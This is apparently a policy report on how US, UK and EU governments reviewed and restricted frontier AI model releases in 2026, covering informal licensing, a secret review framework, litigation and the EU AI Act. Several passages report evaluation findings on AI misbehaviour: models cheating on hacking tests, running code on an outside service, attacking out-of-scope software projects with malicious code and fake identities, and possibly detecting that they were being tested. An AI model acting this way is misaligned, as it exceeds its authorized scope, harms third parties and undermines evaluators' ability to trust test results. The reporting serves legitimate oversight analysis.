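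UK AISI also examined behavior outside the scope of the White House's request. It found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. In its hacking tests, it caught Sol trying to cheat in 12 percent of samples, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. During one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

CAISI's work is much less visible. OpenAI's July card covers the model that American officials had delayed, but its sections on hacking and safeguards contain no CAISI results. The card for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.5, had a section on CAISI's cyber evaluation. CAISI was reportedly told in June to pause its public reports, which may explain the difference, although OpenAI might have left the results out for its own reasons.

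| Government body | Access to GPT-5.6 | Published findings | Known effect and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONCD and the White House science office | Previews of the launch plans and the models' abilities, over about a month | None | Launch limited to about 20 companies for 13 days (grade 3) |
| CAISI | Tests before the public launch; length not disclosed | None in the card's cyber or safeguards sections | No known change to the model (grade 0) |
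| UK AISI | Early access to Sol and several rounds of attacks on the safeguards; dates not disclosed | Results on hacking, sabotage and cheating; universal jailbreaks in every round | Repairs aimed at the reported jailbreaks (grade 2) |

There is also some doubt about whether OpenAI was ready for the open launch that Altman said it had been planning. The June card records only a decision that the safeguards were sufficient "for the preview period". The decision that they were sufficient for general availability appears in the July card. OpenAI may just have adapted the wording once it knew the launch would be limited. But if its own reviewers had reservations about an open launch, the government's request disrupted the company's plans less than Altman implied.

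### The case for calling it licensing

Several critics described the arrangement as de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day of the limited launch, argued that the June order was really establishing an involuntary preapproval system, and that the cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had confirmed this. Three days later, Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that a different explanation had been possible after June 12, namely that the administration was singling out Anthropic, with which it was already feuding. The request to OpenAI made that much less likely.

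Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, as Roytburg and Nolan reported. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was "repurposing existing legal authorities" to create a de facto licensing system. Their objections went beyond the burden on developers. Unlike most license applicants, OpenAI's prospective customers could not read the criteria or appeal a refusal.

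Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress focuses on how a president might abuse such a power. He suggests that officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. He doesn't claim that either has happened. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but he objects that nobody outside the executive branch could find out about an abuse or stop it.

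Conner treats the green light of July 7 as formalizing government approval of releases. He leaves out the White House's denial, which appears in the same Axios story. The denial was self-serving, but it matters to his argument because a government that wants developers to believe they need its permission would not normally announce that they don't. But officials give up little by publicly denying it if developers have already concluded from what happened to Anthropic that they do need permission.

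### The case against

The administration's defenders can point to the order's legal provisions, which the Congressional Research Service describes as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing rules out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It adds that the order still creates a government test for when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

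Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* goes further, arguing that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing this way because the order invokes no statute and courts would quickly block a permit system that lacked one. This is a strong argument about what the government could win in court, but it is less useful for predicting what developers will do. A court can act only if somebody sues, and a company that has agreed to a request has no order to challenge.

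Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, warned that developers that take part in the order's review would have limited ability to contest a designation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asked whether officials might use the review period to extract concessions or impose "soft mandates". OpenAI made a large concession within weeks, before the review process existed.

The Just Security article contrasted the voluntary AI order with export controls. That distinction weakened when Commerce later applied export controls to an AI model, Fable 5. Even if the legal basis was doubtful, a developer considering a refusal had to account for the months its model might be offline before a judge agreed with it.

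The same article suggests that companies might also cooperate because they benefit. A large developer that helps write the rules can become a "trusted partner" and leave smaller competitors to catch up. OpenAI had shown some interest in such rules. On the day Trump signed the order, it published its own proposals for governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that it would push for mandatory evaluations. This is consistent with its objection to the GPT-5.6 process, which seemed compulsory but had no known rules.

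### How well the licensing label fits GPT-5.6

The critics are probably right that OpenAI needed approval in practice to release GPT-5.6. Officials reviewed the customer list, the cabinet member who had just shut down a competitor's model wanted agencies to sign off, and OpenAI held back a product it wanted to sell until officials reportedly cleared it. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, and the evidence on motive is circumstantial. But OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement and accepted it anyway, as one would expect of a company that saw refusal as risky.

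It is more doubtful that this amounts to a licensing *system*, because a system should treat similar cases alike. Commerce took Fable 5 offline over a technique that got around some of its safeguards, even though testers had earlier failed to find a universal jailbreak. The administration allowed the public release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after its limited launch, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected more.

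The two decisions may have differed for good reason. Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, was somewhat better at hacking than Sol, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 might expose greater hacking ability. OpenAI had also been repairing its safeguards, while officials believed Anthropic had refused to repair its own. It is unclear whether American officials had seen the British results. But they published no standard that explains both decisions, and a developer could not have predicted the second decision from the first.

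A week before the OpenAI request, Axios' *AI+ Government* had described this pattern as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. That description fits the evidence better than "licensing", but it is no more favorable, because a developer facing improvised decisions must seek approval without the predictability of a license.

### What later releases can and can't show

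Two cases in one month are weak evidence for a claim about all future releases. Later models should provide a better test. They include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Meta's Muse Wonder and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

A launch without visible restrictions would not show whether the developer had needed government approval, because officials might have given it quietly before anyone outside knew of a review. The public learned about the limits on GPT-5.6 because someone leaked Altman's memo and OpenAI then criticized the process in its launch post. A developer that got quick approval would have much less reason to mention it. A staged launch would be just as ambiguous, because a developer can restrict a release voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

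If a developer released a highly capable model after refusing a review, or over an official's objection, and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence that the process is voluntary. A second export order against a developer that had declined to take part would be strong evidence for the critics. Outsiders could recognize either case only if they knew which models the government considered covered and what it had asked of each developer.

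Agencies finished the framework in August, but it was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and who has been allowed to see it. Without knowing which models it covers, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that skipped the review was defying the government or had a model below the threshold.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The government findings in the hacking and safeguards sections of OpenAI's card came from UK AISI, which had early access to the model. If the framework restricts such access for foreign agencies, a future card could have no government results in those sections, further reducing an already limited public record.

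## British testing and European Union powers in 2026

UK AISI supplied the government findings in OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6's hacking abilities and later published reports on OpenAI's next two flagship models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It still could not require a test or stop a launch. The European Union has stronger powers, but only since August 2026. Under its AI Act, officials can demand a developer's documents, test its model and have the model taken off the European market.

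### UK AISI's ties to the security agencies

UK AISI is part of Britain's science and technology department. For its hacking tests, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organizations defend their networks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

GCHQ therefore has the same two jobs as the NSA, spying and defense, and could use what the testers learn for both. Its conflict of interest is milder than the NSA's, because GCHQ doesn't decide which models count as dangerous or who gets them first. It is unclear how much of the testers' work reaches GCHQ's intelligence side.

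### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI measures hacking ability on simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. In its earlier networks, the institute planted a weak route for models to find. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these earlier networks, and dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second.

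The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research, has stronger security controls and contains no planted route. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

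| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its networks before.

A setup error made the test easier than UK AISI intended. The models started with extra access to internal systems, like an attacker who already had a foothold, but they had no passwords. The result is better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can get into one. Nobody was defending the network, so the test can't show whether a security team would have caught the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks, which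 gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

UK AISI ran the test with the models' hacking safeguards switched off, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect public use. A customer would need a jailbreak to get the same abilities. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, although OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists them much better.

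### Tests before launch, reports after

UK AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and the institute published its report on December 1. Officials had the results in time to warn OpenAI before the release, but the public could not read them until two weeks after it. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy came before or after its September launch.

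According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the tested version had. UK AISI had deliberately tested the model without its usual protections, so this difference does not show that the test changed the release. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking by launch day, and the institute's results supported that rating, but there is no sign that they caused it.

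The institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, giving it a hacking evaluation to complete in a simulation. The model attacked software projects that were not part of the task in 29.2 percent of runs, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked such projects in 6.3 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra typically wrote malicious code for a project and invented fake identities to submit the code for review.

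Two days before the launch, OpenAI had told the public nearly the opposite. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) described the model as "far more likely than GPT‑5.6 Sol" to respect explicit restrictions and stay within its authorized scope. Both findings may be correct, because OpenAI's claim is largely about explicit restrictions. When UK AISI told the model more plainly that anything not listed was off limits, full attacks in the 10 most provocative scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The model may also have detected that it was in a simulation, which UK AISI named as the main limitation of the test. The 29.2 percent figure is still relevant to customers who do not spell out the limits. OpenAI's system card has two sections on UK AISI's evaluations, but UK AISI published its own 32-page report 25 days after the launch.

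OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. It attributed the delay to its own safety framework and to an earlier incident in which AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a hacking evaluation, and didn't mention UK AISI. OpenAI's leadership also decided that the safeguards were good enough, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

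In late September, OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). The reason resembles UK AISI's finding, published a day earlier, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the institute prompted the decision. No public evidence shows that British testing changed either Astra release, and both consultations rate effect grade 1 (information shared).

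SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, published a clearer record of its testing. It got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. An early version, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The practical gain may have been small, since versions with full safeguards had refused all along. But because SecureBio described the fix and published the dates of its access and reports, outsiders can see that OpenAI made the fix after SecureBio's finding and before the launch. UK AISI could publish the same facts without helping attackers.

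### Whether goodwill makes UK AISI too gentle

An institute that depends on developers for access has a reason not to embarrass them. The report on GPT-6 Astra is good evidence against the strongest version of this worry, because it contradicted the impression OpenAI had given of the model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also openly describes the flaws its testers keep finding, though it reports improvement too. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other.

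The more serious weakness is that officials still leave out information such as a full list of the models tested and what developers did with the advice. A developer that refused access or ignored a warning might never appear in a report. The Zero Energy results also cover only OpenAI's models. UK AISI expects to test other developers' models in future, but it will need those developers' agreement.

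### What developers owe the European AI Office

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. Since August 2, 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each one, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

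The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

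The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

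Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the AI Office its general safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. The model report covers the risks, the tests and why the developer considers the model safe enough to release. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim version first. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

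### What the AI Office can order

For the first year the duties applied without the Commission's main means of enforcing them. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission, acting through the AI Office, could:

- demand a developer's documentation and any further information needed to check compliance
- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code
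- require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Act calls the last of these a power to "request" measures, but unlike the White House in its approach to OpenAI, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. The Commission can also turn a developer's promises into binding commitments. If Anthropic had made its four promises about Fable 5 to the AI Office during a formal dialogue on systemic risk, officials could have made at least the promised safeguards enforceable.

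In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring. The proposal didn't change the August 2026 date for these powers. It is unclear whether the AI Office has used any of these powers. The Act encourages informal dialogue before a formal demand and doesn't require officials to announce when they ask a company for information. A recall would be hard to hide, but a developer might quietly fix a model to avoid one.

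### The six questions in Britain and the EU

| Question | UK AISI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer decides on access and release | The Commission, acting through the AI Office |
| Under what published authority and standard? | No statutory power; access by agreement | A public law and Code, though "systemic risk" leaves much to judgment |
| By what deadline? | None | Developers have deadlines for notices and reports; the AI Office has none for finishing an evaluation |
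| With what recorded reasons? | Technical reports on some models; rarely what the developer did in response | Demands must state their legal basis and purpose |
| Who can review the decision? | The institute issues no order to appeal | EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine |
| What do officials report publicly? | Selected test results, often after launch | A list of models with systemic risk; no duty to announce each demand |

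A developer has far more legal protection when dealing with the AI Office than OpenAI had when American officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. The public gets less from the law than it might expect, because developers send their full model reports to the AI Office but the Code asks them to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to reduce risk. The public can learn more about GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability from UK AISI, which has no legal power over the model, than from the AI Office.

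### Whether the AI Office can act in time

The Act doesn't require approval before a launch. The AI Office may learn early that a large model is in training, but it can't tell much about what the model can do from a notice about computing power, and the full safety report can arrive three weeks after release. UK AISI, by contrast, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the public did. If a model's weights are freely downloadable, a recall may achieve almost nothing, because copies will already be on other people's computers.

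The procedure also takes time. The AI Office must consult a board of member states before any evaluation, and it can evaluate a model to check compliance only after finding the developer's documents insufficient. The Act doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a recall, but officials who skipped one would have a weaker case in court. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a three-month inquiry into the first model would have ended after many customers had moved to the second.

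The AI Office may also have too few specialists. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, slightly more than UK AISI has, but they also handle AI policy, research funding and the Act's other rules, so few of them can be experts in testing models for hacking or biological risks. The Commission can hire outside experts, and a scientific panel can alert the office to a dangerous model. The office can also use published findings. UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's fake identities and malicious code, for example, would give the office a specific reason to demand OpenAI's own test results, which UK AISI can only request.

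## Secrecy, courts and Congress, August to December 2026

At the end of July 2026, American agencies finished their framework for reviewing AI models before release, and they kept it secret. When a nonprofit sued for the text, the government withheld all of it. Developers dealing with the European AI Office, by contrast, can read the rules. A developer that objected to an American decision would have few easy arguments in court and strong reasons not to sue. In December, Congress was still considering bills to replace informal consultation.

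### A framework for invited companies

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the agencies had met the deadline in the June executive order. On August 4 the White House went through the framework with invited companies. An official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark quoted in a court brief, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

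The brief also collects what people briefed on White House meetings told Axios about the framework's contents. The framework reportedly applies to closed-source models whose advanced abilities might threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define either the abilities or the threat. That sounds broader than the order, whose classified threshold concerns only hacking. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review, during which the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment, log all access and restrict its own employees' use of it.

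If the account is accurate, the limit on employees' access could hinder developers the most. Developers use new models in their own research, and engineers who can't use a model would struggle to fix the flaws that testers find in it.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A voluntary American review can't do much about Chinese developers, but American developers also publish weights, and some might agree to a review. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

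### The lawsuit for the records

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act to ONCD, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the same information about the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse for software flaws, and for the agencies to expedite the requests. ONCD answered that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources".

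ONCD would not have needed long to find a policy that the White House had just presented to industry, even though agencies were busy with FOIA requests. The government received a record 1.7 million of them in the last fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order issued before the case is decided, to release the records by September 30. Judges rarely grant these in records cases, though they have when the records would be of little use later. The group argued that new models were going through the review under rules the public couldn't examine in time, and that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

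By mid-September the White House science office had released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On September 15 the two sides told the court they had narrowed the request to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms GOLD EAGLE gave to companies, documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs.

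On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. It may not have breached that agreement, because the group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus to expect agreement on "a production schedule", which would set when the government had to respond but not what it had to release.

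### What the October index reveals

The government sent its refusal with an index that describes each withheld record so that the other side and the judge can assess the reasons for withholding it. The index covers 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Main grounds claimed |
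|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, privileged internal communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 in total | June 25 to September 17 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

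The 28 messages are the index's most informative entry. The first was sent the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before officials finished the framework, so they were clearing organizations before they had final written rules. The last was sent two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, so clearing partners had become a regular activity, not just an emergency measure for the two June cases. The index doesn't list the models or the number of organizations officials turned down.

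All but one of the messages are emails. The other is a Commerce Department letter, possibly the June 26 letter that let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 organizations. If so, the government is withholding a letter that reporters have already described.

In July a White House official had said that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with messages to labs about which partners the government had cleared. The official could answer that he meant public launches, and that the June order openly gives the government a part in choosing early users. But a developer wanting to add a customer to a preview would probably not have felt the decision was entirely its own.

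The index also describes the messages as being about "a covered model", although some of the messages predate the framework. Officials may have used the term loosely in October for models they had never formally designated, or they may have designated some models in June under an early version of the test.

The only record the government identified as covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE is a draft of the executive order, written three days after President Trump cancelled the first signing. In it, ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, discuss authorities. The government listed no legal memo on the final order and no document setting out GOLD EAGLE's terms for companies. Either companies joined GOLD EAGLE without written terms or the search missed them.

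### The reasons for secrecy

The government warns in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is easy to believe for the partner lists, because an organization with early access to a powerful hacking model is an attractive target, and unauthorized users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The government also says it derived the lists from confidential customer lists that developers submitted, and OpenAI wouldn't want Anthropic to know which companies pay it the most.

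However, Anthropic named Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase as partners in Project Glasswing, so at least one developer thought publishing some names was safe. The government could also black out the names and release the rest, including any reasons in the messages, but it says it can't separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

The case for withholding the framework is weaker. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and an official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy also notes that the June order calls for classifying only the method of testing models, not the framework. But officials may have classified the framework later, or it may contain details of the tests.

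The other two grounds fit the framework even less well. The privilege for internal deliberations usually protects advice given before a decision, but the framework is a finished policy that officials discussed with outside companies. The statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, mainly covers information that companies and the government share about cyber threats. But the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a page.

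Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by November 6. The judge can read the documents in private, but in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's case over the policy on software flaws, the nearly complete text did not come out until 20 months after the request, long enough for developers to release several generations of models.

### What a court could review

Even a developer that had the framework would have trouble challenging a decision in court. Companies usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or poorly explained decisions. But section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions from that act's rules on judicial review. Transformer called the order against Claude Fable 5 "entirely arbitrary", but a court might have no power to consider that objection.

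The section has an exception for civil penalties, so a developer might get a fuller hearing by defying an order and contesting the fine. It would also risk criminal charges.

A developer can still argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, made both arguments after Commerce restricted exports to it over alleged forced labor, which the company denied. It sought an injunction, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The D.C. Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to grant one because the company was unlikely to succeed, according to Justia's summary of *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022).

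To win this kind of claim, a company generally has to show that the agency plainly broke a clear command in the statute. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute, because scholars called the order's legal basis uncertain, and uncertainty may be enough for the government to win. Anthropic would still have had a better case than Changji Esquel, because Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied it to every foreigner.

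Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also rely on an exception in the export rules for software that is already widely available. This argument is hard to reconcile with the company's best one, that people who chat with Fable 5 never receive the model, because if they never receive it, Anthropic has hardly distributed it widely. Lawyers may argue both in the alternative, but a judge would notice the tension between them.

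Developers can take some hope from Donohue (2026), a Georgetown law professor, who finds that courts have become less willing to defer to the government on national security and expects the Administrative Procedure Act to apply to more of this field. She cites *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. But the Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, most of which doesn't apply to export cases, so it helps less there.

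### Threats without an order

OpenAI had no order to challenge when it limited GPT-5.6. Its best precedent would have been *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. The gun-rights group alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. At one meeting she allegedly offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Court let the lawsuit proceed, holding that officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use threats of government action to punish or suppress speech.

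Courts in such cases consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A developer in OpenAI's position would have a strong argument on the second point, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had taken a competitor's model offline 12 days before he spoke to Sam Altman. The other points are harder to show, since public accounts of that call describe a wish for more testing and don't mention a threat.

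OpenAI would also have had to show that officials were suppressing speech, which is what *Vullo* protects. The officials said they were worried about hacking, and nobody has suggested that they disliked anything GPT-5.6 would say. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits the precedent better. In her August ruling, Judge Rita Lin wrote that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic because it had criticized them (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The appeals court that ruled for the Pentagon under a different law saw only a contract dispute.

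The National Rifle Association sued even though the threats were directed at its insurers. A customer could likewise, in principle, sue over government pressure on a developer that chose not to complain, but the customer would first have to prove that the government caused its loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by social media users because they couldn't show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. A customer denied access to GPT-5.6 in June could at least have cited Altman's statement that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

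### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment would matter much more if courts treated a model or its answers as speech. A rule requiring permission before publication would then be a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. The government would have to set clear standards, decide promptly, justify each refusal and let a court review it quickly. A secret framework with an undefined national security test would almost certainly fail.

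In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a precedent from the fight over cryptography, a federal appeals court held that encryption source code is protected speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas to one another. Model weights are harder to see as speech because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read. A model's answers look more like speech, and people have some right to receive information. But when an agent breaks into a network, officials can say they are regulating conduct rather than speech.

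A related argument comes from sanctions law, which bars the president from using certain emergency powers to restrict "informational materials". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, argued in its lawsuit over Fable 5 that the model and its outputs qualify. But Harvard Law Review notes that the export rules Commerce used have no such limit. The argument would mainly stop the government from switching to its emergency powers if its theory under the export rules failed.

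### Why developers negotiate instead

Legion, not Anthropic, sued over Fable 5. It filed on June 23 because it had built its legal software on Anthropic's models and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "existential" and said the order went beyond the export control statute. Asked about the suit, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for and left the court with little reason to rule on the order's legality.

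Anthropic had shown it was willing to sue by taking the Pentagon to court twice in March. But the laws behind the Pentagon's designations allow for judicial review, and the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic give up a principle, whereas Commerce wanted a problem fixed. Anthropic got both models back in 18 days by negotiating, while the appeals court took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's exclusion. Rozenshtein argued that the government was also in a hurry to settle because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

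A developer that sues also risks its future dealings with the government, because the same officials may review its next model, approve its customers and buy its products. Competitors are ready to take its place. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic in February. Huamani notes that both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not welcome an open conflict with a regulator that could take the main product offline.

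Perhaps developers don't sue because they find the government's requests reasonable, but outsiders can't tell from the absence of lawsuits whether this is the reason. Without lawsuits, the legal questions remain open, and the government can continue using powers that a court might have taken away.

### Favoritism, mistakes and informants

Early access to a powerful model is worth a lot of money. A bank that scans its software with a new model in June may fix flaws that a competitor finds in its own software only after an attack in July. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the June order sets no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can check whether an organization should have qualified.

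Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that Protect Democracy expects abuse because the administration has used its regulatory power to set companies against one another and has retaliated against an AI company before. There is no public evidence that officials have chosen a trusted partner for political reasons. The 28 messages the government is withholding could show whether they have.

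Those messages alone would not be enough. Suppose officials approved 90 percent of the customers one developer proposed and 60 percent of another's. The second developer might have proposed more companies with foreign ties, or officials might have held a grudge against it. An inspector general with access to the full lists and the reasons for each refusal could tell which explanation was right without publishing any names.

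Even impartial officials could produce a skewed list, because they start from the customers that developers submit, and developers have an incentive to put their biggest customers first. A rural water company with old software and one part-time engineer may need early access more than a bank does, but AI companies are unlikely to nominate it.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A company that officials reject may never learn that they considered it, so it can't point out that they confused it with another firm or relied on an old ownership record. In comments to Marcus, El-Mallawany warned of both corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency". The Next Web reported that the Fable 5 order cut off UK AISI, which was testing the models at the time. Officials may not have intended that effect.

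Officials also rely on companies that have their own interests. Amazon's report, which led to the Fable 5 order, is more credible in one respect because Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, stood to lose money from a shutdown. Officials never named the five other companies that called them. If some were Anthropic's competitors, they stood to gain while its best model was offline for 18 days.

A company that wanted to report a jailbreak in a competitor's model would seldom have to invent one. UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, so a determined company could probably find a jailbreak in any leading model. A report of a jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that a model is more dangerous than others. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked whether the government now has a kill switch for every new vulnerability, "regardless of who makes the claim".

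Officials need reports from outside companies, which sometimes find flaws that government testers miss. Officials could make these reports safer to use by asking informants to declare their financial interests, giving the developer the evidence in writing, and trying the same technique on other models, including the informant's own. Anthropic had to run such a comparison itself after the order.

### What Congress has done

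Congress has mostly asked questions. On June 18, a bipartisan group of members wrote to Lutnick to demand the legal and technical basis for the Fable 5 order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which had not confirmed who signed. A House committee questioned the head of BIS about the order in July, and Senator Ted Budd objected to the halt in CAISI's publications. None of this led the administration to publish the framework.

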